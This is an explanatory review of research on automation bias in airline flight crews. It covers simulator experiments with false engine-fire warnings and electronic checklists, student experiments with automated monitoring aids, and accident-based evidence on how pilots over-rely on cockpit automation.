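# Automation bias in airline flight crews: what simulator studies, line observation and accident reports show

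## What does automation do on an airliner, and what is automation bias?

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue, such as a warning light or a computed recommendation, instead of seeking and weighing the other information available. Pilots show it when they act on an alert or instruction that is wrong, or when they miss a problem because no system alerted them to it. Psychologists working with NASA studied it under that name in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the work of flying an airliner. Airline crews are an interesting test of it because they have long training, their equipment rarely fails, and they can check most of what the automation displays against another source.

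### One flight, from departure to landing

Two pilots fly a modern airliner. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the automation, while the pilot monitoring checks that path and handles the radio and other duties. The captain and first officer commonly swap these roles from one flight to the next. Monitoring covers more than the other pilot's flying. In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, Sumwalt and colleagues counted as a monitoring error any failure to watch or cross-check the aircraft's trajectory, the automation's entries and modes, or the state of systems such as fuel.

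At the gate, the crew type their route into the flight management system (FMS), the computer that stores the route and can steer the aircraft along it. The FMS draws the route on a map display and predicts times and fuel. The crew can compare its courses and distances with the flight plan and the chart. In flight they also have raw data, which are instrument readings that a pilot can use to check what the automation reports or does. For navigation, these are bearings and distances from ground radio beacons. A wrong entry can go unnoticed for a long time. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, describe a crew who entered their starting latitude as north instead of south in an earlier kind of automatic navigator. Neither the crew nor the equipment detected the mistake until after takeoff, and the aircraft had to go back because the device could not be reset in flight.

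Before takeoff, the crew run their checklists. An electronic checklist shows the items on a screen and automatically ticks off those a sensor can confirm, such as the flap position. When a fault occurs, it also brings up the relevant procedure. The crew can catch an error in the checklist by looking at the lever, switch or gauge itself.

The autothrottle sets the engines to the computed thrust for takeoff and can later adjust thrust to hold a chosen speed. The engine and airspeed displays show its targets next to the actual values. The flight director calculates the pitch and bank needed to follow the selected path and shows them as bars over the artificial horizon. The pilot, not the flight director, moves the controls to keep the bars centred. The bars show only a steering correction, so a pilot can keep them centred while flying to the wrong place. The pilot can check them against the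 attitude, heading, altitude and course deviation on the same display.

After takeoff the pilot flying usually engages the autopilot, which moves the controls to follow the same commands. The pilots either let it follow the FMS route or set a heading, speed or altitude on the mode control panel, a strip of knobs and buttons above the instruments. Short text labels at the top of the main flight display, called the mode annunciation, show what the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle are doing. The labels are easy to overlook, but they matter because the modes work in combination. Flight Safety Foundation guidance explains that the first generation of these systems only partly linked the autopilot's modes with the autothrottle's, and the next linked them completely. In one pairing the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose while thrust stays fixed. In another the autothrottle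 controls speed and the autopilot holds altitude. A crew who mistake one for the other may believe that the automation is maintaining their speed when it isn't, which they can check against the raw data on the airspeed indicator. Wiener and Curry collected a similar incident, in which an aircraft levelled off automatically with its throttles at idle and slowed nearly to the stall before the crew added power. The two researchers could not tell whether the autothrottle was on or the crew merely expected it to be.

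In cruise, the engine indication and crew alerting system (EICAS) does much of the monitoring. It shows engine data and reports faults in messages ranked by urgency, with lights and sounds for the serious ones. It was needed because alerts had multiplied. Wiener and Curry reported 188 warning and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the 747, most of them added one at a time, often after an accident. Pilots can check a message against temperatures, pressures and fuel quantities, and against what they hear, smell or feel.

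TCAS, the airborne collision-avoidance system, interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and plots them on a display. If one comes too close, it issues a resolution advisory (RA), a spoken and displayed command to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Pilots have little independent information to check an RA against. They can look out of the window, but they may pick out the wrong aircraft, and the controller may be working from different information.

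During descent the terrain warning system becomes important. The original ground proximity warning system (GPWS) worked mainly from the aircraft's height above the ground directly below and how fast that height was shrinking. Its successors, known as TAWS, also compare the aircraft's position with a terrain database, so they can warn of a ridge ahead. They colour high ground on the map and give voice alerts, the most urgent of which is an order to pull up. Pilots can check the map and alerts against the altimeters, the distance to the runway and the minimum safe altitudes on the chart. For the last few miles the autopilot can follow the radio beams of the instrument landing system. A pair of pointers shows any deviation from the beams, but not whether a beam itself is bent. In another of Wiener and Curry's incidents, a bend in the glide path 500 feet above the ground made the autopilot pitch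 sharply down. The pilot was fully aware of this but reacted so late that a very low pull-up was needed, so supervising automation involves more than noticing what it does.

### Automation bias, its two errors, and complacency

In *Automation Bias*, an experiment with pilots of highly automated aircraft, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues define the term as errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort and is usually right. Trusting a reliable system is sensible, because a pilot who checked every message against every gauge would get little else done. It becomes a problem when the pilot relies on the cue instead of looking at other evidence when there is time to do so.

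An omission error is a failure to notice or act on a problem because no automated system announced it. Lee (1989), in *Communications and Decision Making In The Glass Cockpit*, mentions a Boeing 747 that gradually lost cabin pressure over 40 minutes. The instruments showed the loss accurately throughout, but none of the crew noticed. This looks like an omission error, though it is hard to establish from a single case that the crew missed the loss because no system announced it, since people also overlook gauges when they have no automation to help them.

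A commission error is following an automated directive or alert that is wrong. Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on laboratory studies, includes both following a directive without checking it and following it despite contradictory indications. These are different failures and probably need different remedies, since a reminder to look at the gauge won't help a pilot who has already looked and still believed the computer. A pilot who makes a commission error isn't necessarily foolish. Wiener and Curry cite a crew who abandoned a takeoff because of a false stall warning, although airspeed and pitch were both normal, and judge that the pilots probably had little choice but to treat the warning as real.

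Researchers use "complacency" to mean monitoring a task less well when automation performs it than when the person does. For example, a pilot might glance at the airspeed every few seconds while working the throttles by hand, but far less often once the autothrottle is on. Complacency concerns attention, while automation bias concerns what a person decides and on what evidence. Complacency can easily lead to automation bias, because a pilot who has stopped looking at a gauge depends on an alert to learn that it has moved. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, call complacency a flawed monitoring strategy. They also report a reasonable objection, that people ought to monitor a system only as often as its reliability warrants. They reply that aircraft automation is so reliable that this rule would lead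 to almost no monitoring. That seems right, but it leaves open how much checking anyone can reasonably ask for.

### Compliance and reliance

Trust in an alerting system can take the form of compliance or reliance. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance is taking no action when the system is silent, assuming nothing is wrong. A crew makes a commission error when it complies with a bad alert, and an omission error when it relies on the system's silence but there is a problem the system failed to report.

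People's trust in a system's alarms can change separately from their trust that no alarm means no problem. In experiments that Mosier and colleagues review, people whose system often missed problems began watching for problems themselves, but trusted the alarms it did give. People whose system gave many false alarms assumed that it would catch any real problem, but no longer acted on its alarms automatically. In a series of studies with a simulated drone, both adjustments had drawbacks. Participants whose aid missed failures paid more attention to the raw gauges and neglected their other tasks. They also answered alarms faster, which suggests that they were not verifying them. Participants whose aid gave many false alarms began to ignore alarms, including true ones.

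Designers therefore face a trade-off, since a more sensitive detector generally misses fewer events but gives more false alarms. The effects of false alarms may also differ. In one study covered by the same review, alarms that people considered unnecessary because they thought the situation was less dangerous than the alarm indicated raised trust and compliance, while plainly false alarms lowered both.

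### How the question arose

Wiener, of the University of Miami, and Curry, of NASA's Ames Research Center, wrote when cheap microprocessors had made it possible to automate nearly anything in the cockpit. They thought the question was now whether a function should be automated, rather than whether it could be, and they suspected that flight-deck automation might already have gone too far. But they also credited the ground proximity warning system (GPWS) with a dramatic fall in collisions with terrain, although pilots complained about its false alarms.

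Wiener and Curry's most useful idea was to separate the automation of control from the automation of monitoring. Pilots monitor a machine that controls the aircraft, whereas a warning system monitors the pilots. A cockpit can have much of one kind of automation and little of the other, and they associated very high levels of both with boredom, complacency and eroding skill. They had a letter from an airline training manager about good first officers who, after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011, showed "inactivity or complacency" on returning to the older Boeing 707. The airline doubled these pilots' en-route training time. Wiener and Curry also guessed that moderately reliable equipment might be the most insidious, because it works well enough to seem highly reliable but still fails sometimes. They asked under what conditions crews start to treat a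 backup warning system as their primary source of information.

Wiener later studied crews in glass cockpits, where computer screens replace most of the mechanical dials. By then, as Lee describes, the pilot's main task had shifted from controlling the aircraft to managing its systems and watching for rare deviations, which people do badly. Wiener proposed an "electronic cocoon", in which crews would fly as they saw fit within safe limits and the aircraft would warn them, gently and then more insistently, if they strayed outside. This would keep pilots active, but it would also make them depend heavily on these warnings.

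Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, cited evidence that such dependence was already common. Incident reports suggested that altitude alerters and takeoff configuration warnings, installed as backups, had in practice become the primary alert after long periods of dependable service. He acknowledged that accident rates had stayed level or fallen in the ten years since highly automated two-pilot aircraft entered service, but he was concerned about a new class of preventable mishap. He recommended automation that stays subordinate to pilots and that they can predict and understand.

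Some of the concern came from pilots themselves. Crews send confidential accounts of their own mistakes and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) drew on follow-up questions to pilots of advanced aircraft who had filed such reports, with complacency among the topics. *Flight Deck Automation* (1994), a separate work from Wiener and Curry's, sorted ASRS reports into automation failures, programming errors, distraction while programming, and mismanagement or confusion. These categories cover problems with automation in general, and a mistyped waypoint, for example, need not involve automation bias. For automation bias specifically, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* cites evidence of both omission and commission errors in pilots' self-reports, in simulator flights and in tasks given to students.

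### What each kind of evidence can show

In a full simulator, a researcher can give professional pilots at realistic controls the same false message and record what each crew does. The samples are usually small, and pilots in a simulator half expect something to go wrong.

Simplified tasks are less realistic but give researchers more control. Skitka used W/PANES, a NASA computer task in which students track a target while watching gauges and waypoints. Researchers can give one group an automated aid and compare it with a group that has none, to test whether the aid causes people to miss things. This comparison doesn't establish whether airline pilots would behave as the students did.

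Observers riding in the cockpit can record how crews monitor on ordinary airline flights. They will seldom see the automation fail badly, and the pilots know someone is watching.

Incident reports cover a wide range of real events, but only those that a pilot noticed and chose to write up. *The Effect of Interruptions on Flight Crew Performance* names bias in reporters' perception and motivation as the main shortcoming of incident reports. This especially affects omission errors, since a crew who never discover what they missed have nothing to report. "Complacency" is also one of the codes used for ASRS reports, so a count of complacent crews depends partly on the judgement of whoever assigned the code.

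Accident investigators have flight recorders, wreckage and months to work, so they can often reconstruct what the crew had in front of them. But their evidence doesn't include the flights on which crews did the same thing and landed safely. A Flight Safety Foundation task force found inadequate interaction with automatic flight systems to be a causal factor in 20 percent of 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. Nobody can calculate from that figure how risky it is to handle the automation poorly without also knowing how often crews do so and nothing happens.

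## Do airline pilots act on a false fire warning or a wrong checklist?

Pilots often do, at least in a simulator. In two experiments at NASA's Ames Research Center, researchers gave professional pilots a fire warning that the other instruments did not support. Half of the crews in the first experiment shut down the healthier of their two engines, and nearly every pilot in the second shut down an engine that was not on fire. Both results should be read with caution, because the first comes from only twelve crews and the second from a single event of a kind that pilots learn to treat as urgent.

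### A bird strike with three kinds of checklist

The first experiment began as a test of checklists. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) compared two electronic designs with a paper card in a NASA simulator of an advanced twin-engine airliner. Both electronic designs appeared on a touch screen and used sensors to check about 70 percent of the items. With the manual-sensed checklist, the pilot touched each item in turn, and the item turned amber if the computer found it wasn't complete. When the crew called up the automatic-sensed checklist, the computer immediately checked all the items that had sensors and showed the completed ones in green. The pilot then had to deal only with unfinished items and those that no sensor could check.

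Twelve two-pilot crews from one American airline took part, four with each kind of checklist. They trained in the simulator for a day and then flew a trip of four short legs, with normal paperwork and controllers on the radio. An engine problem arose on the last leg. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, analysed how the crews made decisions about it. Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, used the same videotapes to study how the pilots communicated, and gives the fullest description of what happened.

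Before the last takeoff, the crew heard that there were birds near the end of the runway. As the aircraft gained speed, an engine fire light came on with an audible warning, and went out after nine seconds. At the same moment, the crew of another aircraft told the controller that they had hit birds and wanted to return. There was no other sign of fire, such as a very high engine temperature. Both engines had lost power, but the right engine had lost much more and was producing very little thrust. The pilots could hear a low vibration but could not feel anything, because the researchers left the simulator's motion system off.

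Mosier and colleagues counted keeping both engines running as the correct response. Six crews shut down the left engine and had to rely on the other, which was barely working. All twelve crews landed safely.

| Checklist | Crews | Crews that shut down the left engine | Observer's average rating for communication and decision making (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 4 | 1 | 3.88 |
| Manual-sensed | 4 | 2 | 3.83 |
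| Automatic-sensed | 4 | 3, one of which restarted it | 4.3 |

The result is usually given as two percentages. Aviation Today, for example, reported that 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing. Those percentages represent one of four crews and three of four crews. They leave out the manual-sensed group and the crew that changed its mind.

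Mosier and colleagues concluded that an electronic checklist can encourage crews to rely on the system state it displays instead of looking at the system itself. They found that crews with more automated checklists mentioned fewer pieces of information to each other, and that the crews who kept both engines running had discussed the state of the aircraft more. The explanation is plausible, since a pilot has less reason to look at a gauge when the checklist item is already green. But the indication of a fire came from the warning light, which all twelve crews saw, and not from the checklist. At most, the electronic checklists made it easier for a crew to go from the warning to the shutdown without reviewing the evidence.

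Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who carried out the steps from memory with crews who read them from the checklist. They concluded that working from memory also discourages pilots from gathering information. A memorised drill involves no automation, so this finding weakens the case for blaming the computer. Perhaps any method that lets pilots run quickly through a procedure, including an electronic checklist, has the same effect. Segal divides the shutdowns only by type of checklist, so his tally doesn't show whether crews working from memory made up more of one group than another.

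### How much can twelve crews show?

Each group had four crews, so a different decision by one crew would have changed its group's rate by 25 percentage points. If the type of checklist made no difference, and four of the eight crews with paper or automatic-sensed checklists were going to shut down the left engine either way, chance alone would split those four shutdowns three to one, or more unevenly, about half the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is 19 to 99 percent for three shutdowns among four crews, and 1 to 81 percent for one among four. Segal points out that Mosier did not run rigorous statistical tests on the findings. The rise from one crew to two to three is a reason to run a larger experiment, but it can't establish that electronic checklists cause wrong shutdowns, much less that they triple them.

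There was also disagreement about which crews did well. An experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit throughout gave the automatic-sensed group the highest marks for communication and decision making (see the table), and also for managing workload and for handling the aircraft and its procedures. These ratings are not strong evidence either. For communication and coordination, the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant at the usual level, and during the emergency the automatic-sensed crews did not score significantly higher than the paper crews. Two former airline captains rated the videotapes independently, but they gave almost everyone three out of five, so their scores were of no use for comparing the groups.

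The observer and Mosier may both have been right, since they measured different things. A crew can divide the work sensibly, speak clearly, and still agree to shut down the wrong engine. Segal also questions whether the shutdown was a fair test of performance. Many training programmes teach pilots to land first and solve the problem on the ground, and by that standard the best crews were those that returned soonest. Five of the six fastest crews had electronic checklists. However, speed alone is a poor measure, because a crew might return quickly but take an unnecessary risk by relying on a badly damaged engine.

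Segal found no difference between the three groups in the total rate of conversation. The crews who mistakenly shut down an engine did 58 percent of their talking during the emergency, compared with 45 percent for the others. He couldn't tell whether the higher share contributed to the decision or followed from it, as crews dealt with the consequences.

### A fire message with no fire

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues designed the second experiment, published in 1998, to study automation bias directly. Pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft flew simulated trips between Los Angeles and San Francisco, using displays that Aviation Today describes as very similar to those of the Boeing 747-400. Each pilot flew alone, and the researchers later repeated the work with two-pilot crews.

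Three of the events tested for omission errors. The automation loaded the wrong altitude in one and the wrong radio frequency in another, and in the third the aircraft didn't fly the heading it was supposed to. No alert signaled these failures, so the pilots had to find them by comparing what the automation was doing with their instructions. They missed them about 55 percent of the time. That average covers failures of very different importance. An aircraft at the wrong altitude may conflict with other traffic, whereas a pilot on the wrong frequency will usually find out when nobody answers.

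The fourth event tested for a commission error. The engine alerting system, EICAS, displayed a false fire warning. Before the flights, the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indications of an engine fire were available. Aviation Today reports that almost all of the pilots shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs of one, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

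This result is more persuasive than the bird-strike result in one respect, because these pilots broke a rule they endorsed. They can't have done so merely because they didn't know that a message might be false or what else to look at. The bird-strike crews faced real damage and conflicting evidence, and could reasonably disagree about what to do.

Alternatively, the pilots may not have looked at the other indications, or may have looked and still believed the message. Skitka also considers a bias towards action: people may prefer doing something to doing nothing when they face a possible emergency. All three would lead a pilot to shut down the engine, so we can't tell from the shutdown alone which one caused it.

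Training is another possible explanation. Airlines teach pilots to take fire warnings seriously and respond promptly, because an airliner can normally land safely after losing one engine, but a fire left burning could destroy the aircraft. If there were no time to investigate, shutting down a healthy engine would usually be a better mistake than ignoring a real fire. The pilots' questionnaire answers don't entirely rule out this explanation, because people can apply a stricter standard of evidence at a desk than they would with a fire message in front of them. But checking a few more engine indications should take only seconds, so the need to respond promptly doesn't explain why a pilot would skip that check.

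The experiment's design also limits what we can conclude from its two main results. There was only one commission event, and it involved a fire message, one of the most alarming messages a pilot can receive. Nearly every pilot failed it, so the event couldn't separate careful pilots from careless ones. We can learn a good deal from this result about how pilots respond to fire messages, but little about how often they would follow, say, a mistaken recommendation about fuel.

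Another weakness of the 55 percent omission rate is that no group flew the same trips without automation. Skitka's experiment with students did include such a group. Pilots who set altitudes and frequencies by hand also make mistakes, and don't always notice them. The pilot experiment therefore shows that professionals often overlook automation failures, but it can't show how many they missed because they relied on the automation and how many through ordinary inattention.

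### Remembering evidence that was absent

When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked the pilots about their decision to shut down the engine, 67 percent remembered at least one sign confirming the fire, although there had been none. The pilots knew what normally accompanies an engine fire and remembered the cues they would have expected to see.

A pilot might make this mistake in two ways, and he would believe his memory just as sincerely in either case. He might expect a high temperature and misread the engine display, or he might never look at the display and later build a sensible account of his decision from what he knows about fires.

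The false memories make it harder to study automation bias by asking pilots about it. Researchers who rely on confidential incident reports, and investigators who interview crews after an accident, often need to know whether a pilot checked a warning before acting on it. A pilot may sincerely but wrongly say that he did. He may also learn less from the experience than he should, because he remembers following good practice and getting wrong information from the instruments.

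### Does accountability make pilots check?

Psychologists had found that people are less prone to many errors of judgement when they expect to answer for their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether this also applied to automation bias by placing different accountability demands on different pilots. The demands had no significant effect on performance.

One likely reason is that airline pilots already feel accountable. They answer to their employer and the regulator for how they fly, and they are used to having an examiner watch them in a simulator. An experimenter's further demand may not make them feel more accountable, so the groups may hardly have differed in how accountable they felt. Almost every pilot also shut down the engine in response to the fire message, which left the more accountable group little room to do better. And a result that isn't statistically significant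 doesn't rule out a small effect.

Pilots who said they felt strongly and personally accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other information, and they made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same association in a parallel experiment with students, which makes it less likely to be due to chance.

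The comparison doesn't establish that airlines could reduce errors by giving pilots a stronger sense of accountability, because the researchers didn't decide which pilots would feel accountable. A conscientious pilot might both feel more responsible and check more often, without the feeling causing the checking. Catching several errors might also have led pilots to see themselves as accountable. The analysis was also post hoc, meaning it wasn't planned as the main test. Such analyses are more likely to turn up chance results, since there are usually many ways to divide the participants. The planned comparison, which is the better evidence on whether imposing accountability changes behaviour, found no significant change.

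### The errors that electronic checklists prevent

Paper checklists have been involved in serious accidents, and electronic ones were developed in response, so the bird-strike result alone is not enough reason for an airline to keep paper. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) describes how Boeing began developing its electronic version after research in the 1980s linked many accidents to errors in following procedures. That version entered service on the Boeing 777.

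Boorman's clearest example is a crash at Detroit in 1987. An MD-80 crew were distracted while taxiing, skipped the Taxi checklist and went on to the next one without realising. Only the Taxi checklist included setting the flaps. The takeoff warning system also failed to alert them, and they took off with the flaps unset. The crash killed 154 people on board and two on the ground. The 777's checklist always displays the next unfinished list, so it would have shown the crew the Taxi checklist with the flaps marked incomplete. At Houston in 1996, a DC-9 captain skipped a single line about hydraulic pressure. The flaps and landing gear then failed to extend normally, and he landed with the wheels up. An electronic checklist would have kept its marker on the missed line.

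To estimate the overall benefit of electronic checklists, Boorman and a colleague selected 81 accidents to two-pilot jets since late 1978. For each, they estimated the probability that the crew had made a checklist error and the probability that an electronic checklist would then have prevented the accident, and multiplied the two. For example, a 50 percent chance of an error and an 80 percent chance of prevention given the error would count as 0.4 of an accident prevented. The total was 15.2 accidents for a checklist like the 777's. They estimated that a simpler electronic list, with no sensors and no connection to the alerting system, would have prevented 8.3. A more advanced one, which also alerted crews who forgot a takeoff or landing checklist, would have prevented an estimated 19.5.

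These figures are educated guesses. Boorman acknowledges that both analysts were Boeing employees involved with the product, that some accident records were incomplete, and that no experiment has verified the probabilities. The method counts the accidents that an electronic checklist might have prevented but does not subtract any that it might cause. Boeing's designers tried to avoid introducing new kinds of error, and Boorman reports very favourable experience over five years of service, though he calls the user feedback unscientific.

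The estimates help show what an airline would give up by choosing a less automated checklist. Nearly half of the estimated benefit of the 777's design, 6.9 of the 15.2 accidents, depends on the sensors and the link to the alerting system. But the sensors also let a crew accept a green item without looking at the switch or gauge. The link to the alerting system queues the checklist that matches the message, which prevents pilots from choosing the wrong procedure for a genuine fault. If the message is false, though, it offers them a well-organised procedure for a fault that doesn't exist.

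Electronic checklists can also save time. In the NASA simulator, Segal found that crews with the automatic-sensed version completed the checklist after engine start significantly faster than crews with either other version. More recent trials have also found advantages, but those trials were small and tested different things.

Barron (2022), in *Digital vs Paper-Based Checklists in High Performance Single Pilot Aircraft*, gave twenty Royal New Zealand Air Force pilots two emergencies in a simulator of a training aircraft, with either a paper handbook or a digital version of it. Those with the digital version found the right checklist sooner and appeared to have a lower workload, but they took about as long to complete it and flew no more accurately. Barron also noted fewer errors with the digital checklist, but only from qualitative observation, and he treats the difference as a hypothesis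 for further research. He had developed the digital version himself. He recommends that later studies put both checklists in the same place in the cockpit, since position may have affected the results. The aircraft has no autopilot and often carries a single pilot, so the findings may not transfer to an airline crew.

Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, tested a checklist that, once the pilot starts it, carries out many of the steps itself, moving the switches and removing those steps from the list. Six airline pilots used it and six used a reproduction of the Boeing 787's electronic checklist, so the trial measured the effect of adding automation to an electronic checklist, not of replacing paper. Pilots with the new checklist finished 31.3 percent sooner after an electrical failure and 42.0 percent sooner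 after a hydraulic failure. The pilots using the 787 checklist were older on average and had more flying hours, which may account for some of the difference in speed. Workload and awareness of the situation were about the same in both groups, but the pilots with the new checklist found that its display gave too little feedback about what the automation was doing.

The failures in that trial were genuine, and Linskens and colleagues explicitly excluded automation bias and complacency from their study, so their results don't conflict with the NASA experiments. A checklist may help pilots complete the wrong procedure quickly as well as the right one, and a trial with only genuine failures will detect only the benefit.

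Linskens and colleagues' automation has a safeguard relevant to the wrong-engine error. It won't carry out irreversible steps or steps that both pilots must agree on aloud, such as moving an engine's thrust lever or start lever. A crew who believed a false fire message would still have to shut down the engine themselves. How much this protects them depends on whether the second pilot checks the other evidence before agreeing or just reads the same message.

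## Would pilots have made the same errors without the automation?

The 1998 pilot experiment had no comparison group without automation, so it can't show how much of the 55 percent miss rate was due to the automation. If unaided pilots had missed 50 percent of the same problems, the automation would account for only 5 of the 55 percentage points, but if they had missed 5 percent, it would account for 50.

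It is hard to compare pilots' errors with and without automation fairly. When the automation loads the wrong altitude, a pilot flying by hand has no equivalent error to catch unless he makes one himself. Researchers need a problem that arises in the same form with or without automation, such as a gauge that moves out of its normal range. They have mostly run such comparisons with students. An automated aid caused errors that people without it rarely made, but in the main experiment it prevented more errors than it caused.

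### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka gave 80 undergraduates the W/PANES task, half of them with an automated monitoring aid. Tracking a target with a joystick took most of their attention, but they also had to respond to gauges and a map. They pressed the matching button when one gauge entered its red zone, and a reset button when three went red together. When their aircraft passed a waypoint on the map, they pressed one of two buttons depending on its colour. There were 100 of these events, spread over eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

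The aid announced events and indicated which button the student should press. It failed on 12 of the 100 events, giving no alert for six and a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka warned the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways, and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The six unannounced events give the cleanest comparison because neither group received a prompt for them. On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students gave more correct responses.

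| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) doesn't give the unaided students' score for the events in the third row, so the figure there is their total minus the other two rows. According to the abstract of the published version, participants without automation outperformed those who had it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of the total.

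In the discussion section of the NASA report, Skitka gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65 percent. That figure is probably a mistake. The students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, which gives 59 percent, and only 59 percent fits the overall total.

Whether such an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. By the figures in the table, students gave about 0.13 more correct responses per event when this one worked and about 0.52 fewer when it failed. At those rates, the benefit would disappear if the aid failed on roughly one event in five, instead of about one in eight. This is only a rough guide, because people would probably watch a less reliable aid more closely. Aircraft systems fail far less often than the students' aid did, so their net benefit is much larger if all events matter equally. But one missed failure on an airliner could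 matter more than hundreds of helpful prompts.

The unaided students missed an average of only 0.18 of the six unannounced events, which looks a little too low. They got about 18 percent of the 88 ordinary events wrong, and without an aid the two kinds of event should have been much alike. The scoring probably explains part of the difference. On the six events, Skitka counted any response, even the wrong button, as evidence that the student had noticed, but on the ordinary events only a correct response counted. At their ordinary error rate, the unaided students would have got about 1.1 of the six wrong. The aided students missed 2.44, more than twice as many, so the aid still had an effect, but comparing 2.44 with 0.18 may exaggerate its size.

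The aided students tracked the moving target no better than the unaided students did, and they rated the task as equally difficult and reported putting in as much effort. If they were sensibly spending their attention on something other than the gauges, it's hard to see what it was. Settling whether they looked at the gauges as often as the aid's reliability warranted would require a record of where they looked.

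The aid announced 94 percent of events, but the students estimated on average that it had announced only about 81 percent. They underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. So people can rely too heavily on a system even when they underestimate how reliable it is.

Among the students who had the aid, trust did seem to matter. Those who thought that the aid made them more accurate, or that it took over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints, made more errors of both kinds. The correlations in Skitka's table are consistent with this, since the more wrong instructions a student thought the aid had given, the fewer errors that student made (−0.44 for commission errors and −0.35 for omission errors). Skitka misreads these correlations in the text, saying that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the overall picture somewhat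 contradictory.

But the correlation doesn't establish that doubting the aid prevented errors. The students gave their estimates after the task, and a student who had caught several wrong instructions would naturally report more of them.

### When the aid is wrong

The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nine of the 39 students in the analysis followed all six, and only one followed none. Commission errors have no direct counterpart in the unaided group, because those students never received the instructions. But researchers can ask whether people without the aid would have solved the same problem correctly.

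*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared engineering students working with and without an automated aid. The 56 students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that could develop nine different faults. After a long training session and a test, 14 of them diagnosed every fault themselves. The others had an aid that diagnosed the fault. For some of these students it also recommended what to do, and for others it carried out the repair once they agreed. Manzey and colleagues warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

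The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who had it, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without it diagnosed the same fault correctly. It is therefore hard to blame the aided group's errors on the difficulty of the problem. The three versions of the aid had similar error rates, between 36 and 50 percent, though with 14 students in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. As in Skitka's experiment, the aid helped while it was right. Students with the aid diagnosed nearly every ordinary fault correctly, and did so faster than the unaided group, which got about 91 percent right over the same period.

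A second experiment by Manzey and colleagues also provides better evidence about trust than Skitka's correlation. They randomly assigned 88 students to groups, and half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another at the end, 2 of those 44 students accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Because the assignment was random, the difference is more likely to be an effect of seeing the early error.

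None of these participants were pilots. The most relevant comparison for pilots is Galster and Parasuraman (2001), who studied complacency in general aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments. General aviation covers private and other non-airline flying, mostly in light aircraft. The pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with an EICAS than without one, even though an EICAS is meant to help pilots notice such faults. This makes it harder to dismiss the W/PANES result as carelessness by students working for course credit. But an EICAS is mainly airliner equipment, and these pilots may have been less used to it than an airline crew would be. The finding supports the view that automation makes some pilots worse at monitoring, but it does not show how large the effect would be among airline pilots.

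### Failing to look, or looking and disbelieving

Skitka calls it short-circuited analysis when a student follows a wrong instruction without looking at the gauge, and discounting when the student looks but believes the computer anyway.

Skitka tried to separate the explanations by removing the need to look for information. Seventy students read a description of an emergency modelled on the bird-strike experiment and were asked to imagine hearing a bang and smelling smoke in a twin-engine airliner. The computer reported a fire in the first engine and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that the first engine was normal and the second was failing. Skitka checked that each student understood which engine to shut down according to the computer and according to the gauges, and then asked which one they would shut down.

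Each student answered 18 versions of the question, which covered every combination of computer accuracy (50, 80 or 90 percent), gauge accuracy (the same three rates) and distance to the nearest airport (close or far). In places, Skitka gives the highest accuracy rate as 99 percent. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so a student with no preference would average zero.

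The average over all students was 0.01. They generally chose the more reliable source, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. The distance to the airport made no difference.

The individual averages clustered around two points, at 0.33 on the computer's side and 0.33 on the gauges' side. Skitka takes this as a sign that some people systematically prefer computers and others prefer gauges. But the preference may be very mild, and many of the students may have differed only in how they broke ties. The two sources were equally reliable in 6 of the 18 versions. A student who chose the computer in those 6 and the more reliable source in the other 12 would average exactly one third on the computer's side.

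People here did not discount the gauges when they had both the readings and the computer's conflicting information in front of them. Skitka therefore infers that students in the W/PANES experiments followed wrong instructions because they acted without checking the gauges, rather than because they discounted them. On this account, poor monitoring causes both omission and commission errors.

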